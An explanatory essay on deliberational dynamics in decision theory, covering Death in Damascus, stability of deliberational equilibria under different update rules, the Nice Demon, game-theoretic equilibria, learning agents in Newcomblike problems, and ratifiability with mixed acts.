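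Joyce thinks that act probabilities also change their meaning once the options tie and the person has nothing more to learn. They stop being predictions and instead measure how strongly the person's motives favour each act. At p = 0.5, the man can believe that people with his motives go to Aleppo half the time without believing that he himself has an even chance of going.

### The loop without act probabilities

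If Spohn and Levi are right and the man has to give up p, he also has to give up his credence about the book. U(go) and U(stay) then have no values, so he can never judge that one city is safer than the other. He can still calculate V, but V is the same for both cities, so he is indifferent from the start.

Levi welcomes consequences of this kind. He thinks his thesis counts against causal decision theory and also against Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory, which assigns probabilities to acts. The thesis leaves theories that use only the probabilities of outcomes given acts. These theories must treat conditional probability as basic, as Ramsey did, because the usual definition of P(K | A) divides by P(A), the probability of the act.

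The man would also have to be careful about which conditional probabilities he accepted. Rabinowicz shows that having them in both directions can bring p back. Suppose the man thinks that, whichever city is in the book, he will go there with probability 0.9. If q is his probability that the entry is Aleppo, then

q = 0.1 + 0.8p,

p = 0.1 + 0.8q,

and the only solution is p = q = 0.5.

Some of the instability remains even without p. If the man goes to Aleppo, going is worth 0.1 and staying would be worth 0.9. If he stays, the values are reversed. He can work this out from the conditional probabilities alone, so he doesn't need a credence about where he will go to know that neither city is ratifiable.

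Once the man has decided on Aleppo, Levi's thesis no longer prevents him from predicting that he will go there, and he can conclude that Death is probably there too. But if he reopens the choice for that reason, he has to give up the prediction, and with it his reason for reopening the choice. He also has no degrees of inclination, so he cannot calculate how quickly leaning towards a city makes it look worse, or find the point at which the two cities look equally good.

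## Does the reasoning settle, and on what?

Suppose the man in Damascus does have a credence p that he will go to Aleppo, and he revises it as he thinks. A deliberational equilibrium is a set of credences that would not change if he reflected further on his evaluations of the options. At p = 0.5 the two cities look equally good to him, so he has no reason to lean further towards either. That makes 0.5 an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that his reasoning will end there.

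An equilibrium can exist without being stable, and deliberation can fail to converge even to a stable one. An equilibrium is stable if small departures from it die out. Deliberation converges to it from a given starting point if it gets closer until the remaining distance is negligible. A pencil balanced on its tip is in equilibrium, but the slightest draught will topple it. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is in a stable equilibrium because it rolls back after a nudge, but a marble that starts on the floor will never reach the bottom of the bowl.

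### Where the two acts tie

The difference U(go) − U(stay) changes linearly with p. For the man it is 0.8 − 1.6p, which is positive at p = 0 and negative at p = 1. It therefore crosses zero exactly once between those two values, so there is one equilibrium between them.

A self-frustrating choice has such an interior equilibrium only if the gap changes sign. If it does not, as when the journey lowers his payoff by 0.1 and Death is right only 53 per cent of the time, the man settles at p = 0, certain that he will stay. So with two acts there is always somewhere to rest, either where the acts tie or where the person is certain of one act and it is still the better one given that certainty.

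These resting points do not depend on how fast the man changes his mind. According to Harper, Skyrms showed that if a person's information changes continuously with their inclination, an equilibrium reached by one rule that seeks the good is also an equilibrium for every other such rule. With two acts, this is because any such rule raises the probability of the better act, so it can leave an undecided person's probabilities unchanged only where neither act is better.

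### Continuous deliberation

Suppose a remark about the weather in Aleppo nudges the man from p = 0.5 to p = 0.52. Going is now worth 0.484 and staying 0.516, so he leans back towards staying. A nudge the other way makes going look better, so in either case seeking the good moves him back towards 0.5.

If his inclination changes smoothly, this is enough for it to settle. In an appendix to Harper's *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, Skyrms proves that in any problem of this kind, every smooth rule that seeks the good takes p to the interior equilibrium from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. Skyrms assumes only that one act is better below the equilibrium and the other above it, and that the rate at which p changes depends on p alone.

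The proof follows the squared distance from the equilibrium. Let p* be the equilibrium and let y = p − p*. By the chain rule, y² changes over time at the rate

2y × dp/dt.

If p is too high, y is positive and p is falling. If p is too low, y is negative and p is rising. In both cases the product of y and the rate of change of p is negative, so the squared distance shrinks to zero. The man cannot swing from one side to the other, because he would have to pass through p*, where he has no reason to move.

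The simplest such rule makes the speed equal to the gap, so that dp/dt = 0.8 − 1.6p. Its solution is

p(t) = 0.5 + (p(0) − 0.5) e^(−1.6t).

A man who starts at 0.9 is at about 0.58 after one unit of time and 0.52 after two.

The man who buys a camel and then puts his money away is making up his mind in jumps. As Armendt notes, a continuous process like this would not produce such swings.

### Deliberation in steps

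Suppose that the man works in rounds. In each one he calculates the gap, then changes p by some multiple k of it:

new p = p + k × (0.8 − 1.6p).

If the result would be below 0 or above 1, he stops at 0 or 1. A higher k makes his steps larger, whereas a higher index of caution in the Nash rule makes them smaller.

Let e be his departure from equilibrium, p − 0.5. The gap is then −1.6e, and

new e = e − 1.6ke = (1 − 1.6k)e.

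Each round multiplies his departure by 1 − 1.6k. These are the first three rounds for a man who starts at p = 0.9:

| k | Multiplier | p after each round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.74, 0.64, 0.59 | steady approach to 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.26, 0.64, 0.41 | swings that die down |
| 1.25 | −1 | 0.10, 0.90, 0.10 | swings of constant size |
| 1.5 | −1.4 | 0, 1, 0 | swings between the two certainties |

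Below k = 0.625 the multiplier is positive, so he approaches 0.5 from one side. At exactly 0.625 he reaches 0.5 in one round. Between 0.625 and 1.25 he overshoots each time, but each error is smaller than the last. At 1.25 or above he never settles, unless he starts at 0.5. He overshoots because he responds to the gap as it was before he moved, and moving changes the gap.

With this rule, an interior equilibrium of a self-frustrating choice is stable if k times the size of the rate is less than 2. The more reliable Death's predictions are, the smaller k must be for the man's reasoning to settle. k must be below 5 if Death is right six times in ten, which makes the rate −0.4, and below 1 if Death is never wrong, which makes the rate −2. A man with k = 1.1 would settle if Death were right nine times in ten, but if Death were never wrong he would swing between being certain of one option and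 being certain of the other.

The boldest deliberator immediately becomes certain that he will do whichever act now looks best. Game theorists call this best-response dynamics. In the Damascus case, it makes his probability of going to a given city alternate between 0 and 1 without end, which is the circle in the original story. These swings don't show that his reasoning has nowhere to settle, because he jumps past the settling point every time.

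### The Bayesian rule and the Nash rule

Joyce uses the ratio rule that Harper criticised for its needless extra rounds:

new P(A) = P(A) × U(A) / U(status quo).

The formula is called Bayesian because it has the form of Bayes's theorem, with utilities in place of likelihoods. Harper calls it the Darwin dynamic because biologists use it to model how successful strategies spread through a population.

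At p = 0.9, going is worth 0.18, staying is worth 0.82 and the status quo is worth 0.244. The new p is 0.9 × 0.18 / 0.244, or about 0.66. The next two rounds give 0.54 and 0.51. Near the equilibrium, each round removes about 80 per cent of the remaining distance, as the step rule does with k = 0.5. The man's p never crosses 0.5. If Death were infallible, the Bayesian rule would take him to 0.5 in one round from any starting point except certainty.

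Certainty is an exception. This rule multiplies probabilities, so a probability of zero stays at zero, and Huttegger notes that deliberation cannot leave the boundary, where an act has probability 0 or 1. Someone who begins at p = 1 therefore never converges to the equilibrium, even though it is stable and staying in Damascus looks better to him by 0.8. The Nash rule can move him away from p = 1, and with an index of caution of 1 it takes him to about 0.56 in one round.

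The two rules can also disagree about someone who starts undecided. In another appendix to Harper's chapter, Sona Ghosh applied both to Joyce's problem of a person deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion. Of the people with the lesion, 80% would shoot, and they always miss. Of the people without it, 10% would shoot, and they always hit. Hitting is worth 40, not shooting 30 and missing 0. Leaning towards shooting is evidence of the lesion, so the choice is self-frustrating. Shooting and not shooting have equal expected value when the probability of the lesion is 0.25.

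The probability of shooting settled at 0.32 under the Bayesian rule but alternated permanently between 0.07 and 0.86 under the Nash rule. The payoffs, conditional probabilities and starting point were the same, so only the rule can explain the difference.

Whether the reasoning settles depends partly on the scale of the payoffs. In Damascus, where life is worth 1 and death 0, the Nash rule with an index of caution of 1 brings the man steadily to 0.5. If life is worth 10 instead, the same rule leaves him alternating between about 0.15 and 0.85. But decision theory treats the unit of utility as arbitrary, like the choice between metres and feet, so neither the index of caution nor k in the step rule has any meaning until one has fixed the unit.

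The Bayesian rule does not depend on the unit of the utility scale, but it does depend on where the zero is. It cannot handle negative utilities, so Harper and Ghosh had to add 30 to all of Joyce's original payoffs before using it. This slowed the process so much that near the equilibrium each round removed only about 18 per cent of the remaining distance, and the computer needed 164 rounds to reach a fixed value. Adding the same amount to every payoff does not change how the acts compare, so the number of rounds is not a measure of how hard the choice is.

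Ghosh also varied the initial probability of the lesion. At 0.7, the Bayesian rule led to certainty of not shooting instead of an interior equilibrium. This change comes from the decision problem itself. When the lesion is that common, even someone who is sure not to shoot has a 0.34 probability of having it. The acts tie at 0.25, so not shooting is better at every stage. The boundary between the two results is at an initial probability of exactly 0.6, where Ghosh found that convergence was extremely slow.

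### Shrinking the steps

A deliberator who kept swinging between 0 and 1 would presumably notice. Skyrms therefore gives her a little memory, in a modification he calls tempering. Once she registers that she has jumped over the equilibrium and back again, she moves only a fixed fraction as far as the original rule would take her. Each further cycle multiplies her step size by the same fraction.

In his example the equilibrium is at 0.8 and the deliberator starts at 0.5. At first, she jumps to certainty of whichever act looks better. This takes her to 1 and then to 0, which completes a cycle, so she starts to move only halfway towards the act that looks better. She goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. Because she has crossed the equilibrium again, she next moves only a quarter of the way back towards 0.

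This must converge. If she stops crossing the equilibrium after some point, her steps from then on all go in the same direction and stay a fixed fraction of the original rule's steps. She cannot come to rest short of the equilibrium, because the rule would still move her by a definite amount there. If she crosses it infinitely often, her steps shrink towards zero, and each step that crosses the equilibrium starts and ends within one step's length of it, so she must be closing in on it. The argument works for any rule that moves towards the better act and is continuous except perhaps at the equilibrium, including the Nash rule and, if one leaves out the two certainties, the Bayesian rule. Skyrms claims convergence only for problems like Death in Damascus.

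The steps need to shrink in response to cycles. Suppose that the man in Damascus uses the step rule with k = 1, but takes half of the first step, a quarter of the second, an eighth of the third and so on, whatever happens. From p = 0.9 he goes to 0.58, then 0.55, and converges to about 0.53, where staying in Damascus still looks better than going. He has not reached an equilibrium, because his steps became too small to cover the remaining distance. Someone who was just getting tired of the question might stop in the same way.

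### The Nice Demon

In a self-reinforcing choice the equilibrium may exist and yet repel anyone who is not already there. Skyrms describes a Nice Demon who predicts which of two acts a person will choose and arranges a reward that the person receives only if the prediction is right. The person is certain that the demon does not make mistakes. The payoffs are these:

| | The demon predicted Act 1 | The demon predicted Act 2 |
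|---|---|---|
| **Act 1** | 1 | 0 |
| **Act 2** | 0 | 2 |

Let q be the person's probability of choosing Act 1. Since the demon is infallible, q is also the probability that it predicted Act 1. Then

U(Act 1) = q,

U(Act 2) = 2(1 − q),

U(Act 1) − U(Act 2) = 3q − 2.

The acts tie at q = 2/3. Above that, Act 1 is better, so a person who seeks the good raises q further. Below it, Act 2 is better and q falls. Under a continuous rule, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows, whereas in Damascus it always shrinks. Under the step rule, each round multiplies the departure from 2/3 by 1 + 3k, which is greater than 1 for every positive k, so taking smaller steps does not make q settle at 2/3.

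The Bayesian rule has the same effect. These are its first four rounds from starting points on either side of the equilibrium:

| Starting q | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

The first person is on the way to certainty of Act 1 and a reward of 1. The second is on the way to certainty of Act 2 and a reward of 2. Both certainties are stable, because someone nudged slightly away from either will return to it. Only a person who starts at exactly 2/3 remains undecided. (Skyrms also uses this demon to prove a theorem about causal and evidential reasoning, which is a separate matter.)

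In Skyrms's own version, the person starts at q = 0.9 and so ends up with the smaller reward. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, thinks only Act 2 is rational here, although both acts are ratifiable. He criticises Harper's proposal to choose the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility at the last moment of deliberation. Weirich argues that those utilities are out of date once the person has decided, because they leave out the information that the decision provides. He allows that choosing Act 1 may be plausible for people whose thinking takes time, but his own account assumes that thought is instantaneous.

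At q = 0.9, though, the person believes that the demon has probably already predicted Act 1. Act 1 is then worth 0.9 and Act 2 only 0.2, and nothing the person does now can change the prediction, so a causal decision theorist has no reason to switch. But the starting inclination of 0.9 is troubling because it is arbitrary. Seeking the good determines how to revise an inclination but not which one to start with. If the person had started at 0.5, the same rule would have led to the larger reward.

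The starting point matters less if the demon is less reliable. If it is right nine times in ten, whichever act the person chooses, the unstable equilibrium rises to about 0.71, so more starting points lead to Act 2. If it is right less than two-thirds of the time, Act 2 is better even for someone who is certain of choosing Act 1. There is then no interior equilibrium, and anyone who starts undecided and moves continuously ends up certain of Act 2.

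### What belongs to the problem and what to the rule

The payoffs and the probabilities of the states given the acts determine where the acts tie, if they do, and whether leaning towards an act makes it look better or worse. With two acts, this is enough to show that the equilibrium in Damascus attracts every undecided person who seeks the good smoothly, and that the Nice Demon's equilibrium at 2/3 repels them.

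An equilibrium that would be stable under smooth change may be unstable for someone who thinks in steps. Its stability depends on both the problem and the rule, because what matters is the size of the steps compared with the rate at which the gap changes. The rule also determines whether a person can move away from certainty and how many rounds deliberation takes. The starting probability is part of neither the problem nor the rule. It determines where a person ends up with the Nice Demon, but in Damascus it doesn't affect where an undecided person with small enough steps ends up.

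With three or more acts, it becomes harder to tell which features of the deliberation come from the decision problem and which come from the rule the agent deliberates by. In *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory*, Lauro and Huttegger (2020) argue that a decision problem can leave even qualitative features of the deliberation undetermined.

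## What changes with more options, or with a predictor who is also deliberating?

With two acts, a single number describes the man's inclination, so smooth deliberation moves along a line and cannot get past the equilibrium without passing through it. With three acts, his inclination has two independent probabilities and can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty that he will do one particular act. The point can move around the equilibrium without ever reaching it.

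Pacuit reports Skyrms's result that an equilibrium exists, however many acts there are, if the person seeks the good and their information changes continuously with their inclination. But with more than two acts, rules that seek the good no longer have to agree about which way to move. If two of three acts are worse than the status quo, the Nash rule cuts both probabilities in the same proportion, even when one act is much worse than the other, while the Bayesian rule cuts the worse act's probability by a larger proportion.

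### Going round the equilibrium

The Bayesian rule has a continuous counterpart, the replicator rule, which changes the probability of each act at the rate

P(A) × [U(A) − U(status quo)].

A third option does not always make the replicator rule cycle. Suppose the man could also flee to Homs, and that when Death is wrong he is equally likely to have written either of the other two cities. Each city is then worth 0.95 minus 0.85 times the man's probability of going there. The city he is most likely to choose therefore always looks worst, and the rule brings him to a probability of one third for each city.

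Rock-paper-scissors is less forgiving. Imagine a demon who has infallibly foreseen a person's throw and has already committed himself to the same one. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −L. If r, q and s are the person's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, they are also the probabilities that the demon has chosen each, so

U(rock) = s − Lq,

U(paper) = r − Ls,

U(scissors) = q − Lr.

Leaning towards rock makes paper look better and scissors look worse. The person then leans towards paper, which makes scissors look better, and then towards scissors, which makes rock look better, so the cycle repeats. The only equilibrium is a probability of one third for each option.

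Whether the person gets there depends on L. Under the replicator rule, the product r × q × s changes, as a proportion of itself, at the rate

(1 − L) × [1 − 3(rq + qs + sr)].

The expression in square brackets is zero at the equilibrium, where the product is largest, and positive everywhere else. So if L is less than 1, meaning a loss subtracts less than a win adds, the product grows and the person's probabilities spiral in towards one third each. If L is greater than 1, the probabilities spiral outwards, and the person becomes nearly certain of rock, then paper, then scissors. If L equals 1, the product never changes and the probabilities go round the same loop forever.

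### Structural stability

The stability of an equilibrium depends on what happens after a small change in the person's credences. A deliberation is structurally stable if small changes in the problem or the rule leave its qualitative pattern intact, including how many resting points it has, which of them attract, and whether it loops.

A pattern of deliberation can be structurally stable even when its equilibrium is unstable. The Nice Demon is an example under smooth deliberation. Its equilibrium at 2/3 is unstable, and a slightly different reward moves that equilibrium a little, but people near it still move away towards one certainty or the other. In Damascus, a small travel cost moves the equilibrium from 0.5 to 0.4375, and it still attracts the man.

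Structural instability can arise even with two acts. If Death is right with probability a, and travel is free, the gap between going and staying is (2a − 1)(1 − 2p). If Death is right exactly half the time, the gap is zero everywhere, so every value of p is a resting point. If he is right 51 per cent of the time, p = 0.5 attracts all undecided people, and if he is right 49 per cent of the time, it repels everyone who is not exactly there.

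The endless loop in rock-paper-scissors is just as fragile, since it becomes a spiral if L is 0.99 or 1.01. Changing the rule can also end the loop. In the continuous version of the Nash rule, the probability of each act changes at the rate c(A) − P(A) Σc, where c(A) is again the amount by which the act beats the status quo. With L = 1, the sum of the squares of these amounts, S, changes at the rate −2S Σc, so it shrinks to zero and the person settles on a probability of one third for each act. Whether a person ever settles can therefore depend on how they revise their inclinations, even if their payoffs and their beliefs about the demon are the same.

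### Hare and Hedden's objection

Structural stability bears on a dispute about causal decision theory. Hare and Hedden are concerned with what a person subjectively ought to do, meaning what they ought to do given their beliefs. In their example, a hungry party guest doesn't know that the hors d'oeuvres contain botulism. The guest subjectively ought to eat them, although the consequences will be disastrous.

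Under causal decision theory, the man in Damascus should go if p is 0.1 and stay if p is 0.9, even if nothing else about his situation differs. Hare and Hedden call this decision dependence, and on the page *Caspar Hare*, Hare describes their paper as "really against" theories that imply it. To show why decision dependence seems wrong, *Tournament Decision Theory* gives the example that people who know they are lazy, and so will probably stay where they are, should not treat that as a reason to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hare and Hedden among those who favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory also recommends taking one box, and it does so without giving any weight to how likely the chooser is to take each option.

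Lauro and Huttegger reply that both decision instability and structural instability undermine the argument. Decision instability makes the verdict at p = 0.1 in Damascus only provisional, because a man who goes on deliberating smoothly ends up at 0.5 whatever his first inclination was. Structural instability matters when an objection relies on where deliberation leads in a finely balanced case. For example, a critic might complain that causal decision theory leaves people circling forever in rock-paper-scissors when losing is exactly as bad as winning is good. They do circle under the replicator rule, but under the continuous Nash rule they settle at one third for each option. Since causal decision theory does not specify which of these rules to follow, the critic would be objecting to the replicator rule. This reply would not work if losing were worse than winning is good, because people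 then move away from the equilibrium under both rules and never settle, even if the payoffs change slightly.

Appealing to further deliberation also doesn't deal with every kind of decision dependence. With the Nice Demon, people whose initial inclinations are 0.63 and 0.70 have the same payoffs and trust the demon equally, yet they choose different acts. Further deliberation widens the difference between them, and small changes to the payoffs don't remove it. A causal decision theorist has to say either that both choices are rational or that one of the initial inclinations was irrational.

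### When Death has to deliberate too

So far the predictor has finished his work before the person starts thinking. Skyrms compares one such predictor, the Nice Demon, to a partner in a game of pure coordination, and another, the Mean Demon, to an opponent in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Now suppose that Death cannot predict what the man will do and must decide tonight which city to write down, while the man decides where to go.

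Call Aleppo heads and Damascus tails. Death gets 1 if the two choices match and the man gets 1 if they differ. Otherwise each gets 0. Game theorists call this matching pennies. Let x be the man's probability of heads, which was p before, and let y be Death's. Each can find the other's current inclination by repeating the other's calculations, which Skyrms calls updating by emulation. For the man, heads is then worth 1 − y and tails y. For Death, heads is worth x and tails 1 − x. Under the replicator rule,

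dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y),

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

Neither player wants to move when x and y are both one half. From anywhere else inside the square of possible values, they circle that point, because the quantity x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant as they move. The man's movement changes it at the proportional rate (1 − 2x)(1 − 2y) and Death's changes it at the proportional rate (1 − 2y)(2x − 1), and these rates always cancel out.

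If the man starts at x = 0.8 and Death at y = 0.5, the quantity is 0.04. Death begins to lean towards Aleppo, which makes the man lean away from it. When x has fallen to 0.5, y has risen to 0.8, so the man keeps moving towards Damascus. By the time y is back at 0.5, x is 0.2. Then y falls to 0.2 while x returns to 0.5, and finally both return to their starting values.

In the original story, a leaning towards Aleppo immediately makes Aleppo look worse, so the man's inclination changes more slowly as it approaches 0.5. When Death is also deliberating, the man's leaning only makes Death's inclination start shifting towards Aleppo, and it keeps shifting that way until the man's inclination has crossed 0.5. The man is always responding to an inclination that Death formed in response to an earlier one of his own.

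This circle is also structurally unstable. Suppose both players use the Bayesian rule in rounds, each responding to the other's probability from the round before:

| Round | Man's probability of Aleppo | Death's probability of Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.50 |

Each round divides the man's odds of going to Aleppo by Death's odds of writing Aleppo, and multiplies Death's odds by the man's. After eight rounds the man favours Aleppo again, by more than four billion to one. Adding the same amount to every payoff makes the steps smaller, but the odds still spiral outward. In the original story, the same rule took the man's probability of going to Aleppo straight to 0.5.

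A different change makes the spiral close in. Suppose the man gives a small probability d to the possibility that Death infallibly foresaw his choice after all. His credence that the entry is Aleppo is now (1 − d)y + dx, and Death's rule is the same as before. The quantity

x(1 − x) × [y(1 − y)]^(1 − d)

then grows at the proportional rate d(1 − 2x)². It stops growing only when x is one half, and x does not stay there unless y is one half too. So both players approach one half, even if d is only 0.01. At d = 1 the man is back in the original story with an infallible Death. Endless circling therefore requires him to be certain that his own inclination tells him nothing about the entry beyond what he learns by following Death's reasoning.

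### Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium

The point at which both players stop is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of acts, possibly mixed, in which no player could do better by changing only their own act. *Equilibria and the dynamics of rational deliberation* (Skyrms 1992) connects Nash equilibria with the equilibria of individual deliberation. Pacuit gives the exact result for players who begin with the same probabilities, seek the good and update by emulation, when all this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). Under these conditions, every player is at a deliberational equilibrium if and only if the corresponding mixed acts form a Nash equilibrium.

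This is because a player who seeks the good stops only when no act beats the status quo, so every act with positive probability is a best reply to what the player expects of the others. Emulation and the shared starting point make those expectations match the others' actual states of indecision. Nobody has to toss a coin, because the probabilities describe beliefs. In matching pennies, x = 0.5 describes what both players believe about the man's choice.

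The result identifies the resting points but does not guarantee that anyone reaches them, as matching pennies shows. Sometimes, though, deliberation does lead to one. In Pacuit's example, Ann chooses Up or Down and Bob chooses Left or Right. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

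Ann starts with a probability of 0.2 for Up, and Bob with 0.4 for Left. Up is worth 0.8 to Ann and Down 0.6, so she leans towards Up, while Bob leans strongly towards Right. Under the Nash rule with an index of caution of 10, Ann's probability of Up rises to 0.213 in the first round and Bob's probability of Left falls to 0.379. If they continue, Bob's probability of Left drops below one third after the fourth round. From then on Down is better for Ann, so her probability of Up starts to fall, and the two move towards Down and Right. Her first calculation favoured Up only because she had not followed Bob's reasoning far enough.

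Deliberation can also rule out some Nash equilibria. Suppose Ann chooses Up or Down, Bob chooses Left or Right, and each gets 1 if they choose Down and Left and nothing otherwise. Up and Right is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing alone. But Down is better for Ann and Left is better for Bob as long as each gives the other's half of that pair any positive probability. Players who start undecided therefore cannot end up at Up and Right.

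The game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a broader notion, correlated equilibrium, in which the players' acts may depend on private information that is correlated between them. In the first game, suppose a fair coin selects either Up and Left or Down and Right, and each player learns only their own part. If Ann learns that her part is Up, she knows that Bob will choose Left, so she has no reason to depart from Up. The same holds for each of the other instructions. Each player can expect 1.5, compared with two thirds in the game's mixed Nash equilibrium. Skyrms shows how the ratifiability lemma leads to Aumann's result. Players who all know themselves as well as the lemma requires are in a correlated equilibrium, at least relative to their own probabilities. If they also share probabilities, the equilibrium is objective, and if they already know what everyone will do, it is a Nash equilibrium.

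### Learning from repeated trials

Someone who faced the same predictor many times could skip this reasoning and record how well each act had turned out. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study algorithms that estimate the value of each act from experience and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. Their predictors know the learner's act probabilities but not the result of any particular random choice. They prove that if the estimates become accurate and the act probabilities converge, the probabilities converge to a ratifiable combination, in which every act the learner still uses is best given those probabilities. Such a combination always exists if the rewards vary continuously with the act probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable combination is always taking both boxes, so these learners cannot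 settle on taking one box, although that would earn them more.

In Damascus the only ratifiable combination is an even chance of each city. A learner can settle there if it spreads its probability gradually, but not if it gives nearly all of it to whichever city has the higher estimate. Bell and colleagues simulated a version in which survival is worth 10 and dying in Aleppo 5. Gradual learners reliably approached the ratifiable probability of 2/3 for Aleppo, provided they became decisive slowly enough. But with three acts even gradual learners can fail. Bell and colleagues construct a problem in which an equal chance of each act is the only ratifiable combination and prove that, with probability 1, a broad class of learners never converges. They conjecture the same for gradual learners in rock-paper-scissors when a loss is worth -10 and the opponent chooses each throw with the same probability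 as the learner. In their simulations, the more abrupt learner favours one throw after another for longer and longer periods, much like the outward spiral of a deliberating person who loses more from a loss than they gain from a win.

One response is to evaluate policies (rules that assign probabilities to acts) instead of single acts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the convergence results as a reason to do this. It describes an agent for simple repeated choices and Newcomb-like problems that picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward, given its uncertainty. In the Damascus case, a learner that compared policies could discover that choosing each city with equal probability does better than always choosing the same one, which it could not learn from the value of either city alone.

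## Is there any choice that still looks best once it is made?

Smooth deliberation brings the man in Damascus to p = 0.5, but tomorrow he has to be in one city or the other. He could ignore how he reaches a decision and ask whether either option is ratifiable, meaning that it would still be at least as good as the alternatives once he had chosen it. Richard Jeffrey introduced this test in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, to repair evidential decision theory.

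### Deciding and doing

According to Skyrms, examples like Newcomb's problem had convinced Jeffrey that the act with the highest V is not always the one to choose. Jeffrey wanted to correct the theory without adding causal notions to it. He proposed that people imagine having finally decided on an act, work out what probabilities they would then have, and check whether the act has the highest expected utility by those probabilities.

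The test depends on a difference between deciding on an act and performing it. Suppose someone has decided to take one box in Newcomb's problem. To compare this with taking both, an evidential theorist needs the probability that the million is there if the person has decided on one box but takes both. That condition would be contradictory if deciding and doing were the same thing, but a person can decide on one box and then take both through a slip or a failure of nerve.

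If the predictor works by foreseeing the decision, then failing to act on that decision gives no further evidence about the prediction. Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten. Someone who has decided to take one box then assigns a probability of 0.9 to the million being there, whether they go on to take one box or both. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, so the decision to take one box is not ratifiable. The decision to take both is ratifiable, because after making it, taking both is still worth $1,000 more. An evidential theorist who insists on ratifiable decisions therefore takes both boxes.

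This works only if the act provides no evidence beyond what the decision provides. A predictor who also foresaw slips would leave the opaque box empty for most people who decided on one box but took two. Given a decision to take one box, taking both would then be worth only $101,000 and taking one $900,000, so one-boxing would pass the test. Skyrms notes that such a correlation can persist after the decision, and that Jeffrey himself reported an example by Bas van Fraassen, a prisoner's dilemma played against a clone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Jeffrey later conceded that ratification does not always make the evidential theory agree with the causal one. It also notes that a decision and its act can differ in value. For example, driving through a flooded stretch of road may be the quickest route, but deciding to try it may end with a swamped car.

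### The causal version

Weirich and Harper leave out the decision, suppose the act itself, and use U instead of V. In Skyrms's notation, an act A is ratifiable if

U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every available act B,

where

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) u(B, K).

When we suppose that A is chosen, we change only the probabilities of the states. We then use those probabilities to value B, so nobody has to imagine doing A and B together. Harper (1986) explains in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* that the calculation combines two kinds of hypothetical reasoning. The man first reasons backwards from the city he supposes he will choose to what Death has probably written. He then holds the entry fixed and asks how he would fare in the other city. Whichever city he supposes he will choose is worth 0.1 and the other 0.9, so neither is ratifiable. Some theorists rank acts by how far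 they fall short of the alternative in this way.

Even if the man mildly prefers one city, neither choice looks best once it is made. Harper imagines that he could visit his mother if he stayed. If the visit is worth 0.05, then supposing he stays, staying is worth 0.15 and going is worth 0.9. The two options are no longer tied in V, which is now higher for staying, and Reed Richter argued that cases like this show that the evidential theory is superior.

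Harper nevertheless thinks a rational choice must be ratifiable if any ratifiable act is available. Someone who commits to an unratifiable act acquires evidence that the commitment was a mistake. Whether foreseeable regret counts against an act is a separate dispute. Harper's rule is to choose the ratifiable act with the highest present U, so it makes no recommendation when nothing is ratifiable. He accepts this because he regards such cases as pathological, and he thinks they are rarer than they look.

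### A coin that Death cannot predict

Suppose the man decides by tossing a fair coin, going to Aleppo if it lands heads and staying in Damascus if it lands tails. Death can foresee that he will toss it but not how it will land. Whichever city is in the book, the man now has an even chance of being in the other one, so his chance of survival rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

Whether the toss is ratifiable depends on what Death writes when he foresees one. Harper assumes that the probability of each entry, given a mixed act, is the matching average of its probabilities given the pure acts. For a fair coin, the probability that the entry is Aleppo is then

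0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Supposing the man tosses the coin, going directly to Aleppo, staying in Damascus and tossing are each worth 0.5. No option is worth more than the toss, so the toss is ratifiable, though only because ties are allowed. If Death wrote "Damascus" for everyone he expected to toss a coin, going directly to Aleppo would be worth 1 and the toss would not be ratifiable. Tossing a biased coin is not ratifiable either. If the coin gave Aleppo a probability of 0.6, staying in Damascus would be worth 0.58 and tossing only 0.484.

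The loop does not start again when the coin lands. If the man chose Aleppo by deliberating, he would have to conclude that Death probably foresaw it. But if he goes because the coin landed heads, he learns nothing about what is written in Death's book. His credence that the entry is Aleppo remains 0.5, so he has no reason to turn back.

Harper uses the same method on Skyrms's shell game, in which ratifiability at first seems to recommend something foolish. A very good predictor has hidden money according to which of three shells he expects a person to choose:

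| | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shell 1** | $0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shell 2** | 0 | $10 | $200 |
| **Shell 3** | 0 | $100 | $20 |

If the predictor is never wrong, shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure act, although it pays only ten cents. Anyone who chose shell 2 would have done better with shell 3, and vice versa. But using a device that selects shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, and is worth about $73 if chosen. Under Harper's rule, the person should choose the device over shell 1 unless they are already more than 99.86 per cent sure the predictor expected shell 1.

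### When the coin is no help

Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objects that adding mixed acts changes the decision problem. The man in the original story has two options and almost no chance of living. With an adjustable chance device he has infinitely many options, one of which gives him an even chance of living. His chances improve because of a new assumption that Death, who is extremely good at prediction, cannot predict the device's outcome. Meacham doubts that people usually have such devices, and a theory that relies on them gives no guidance to people without one.

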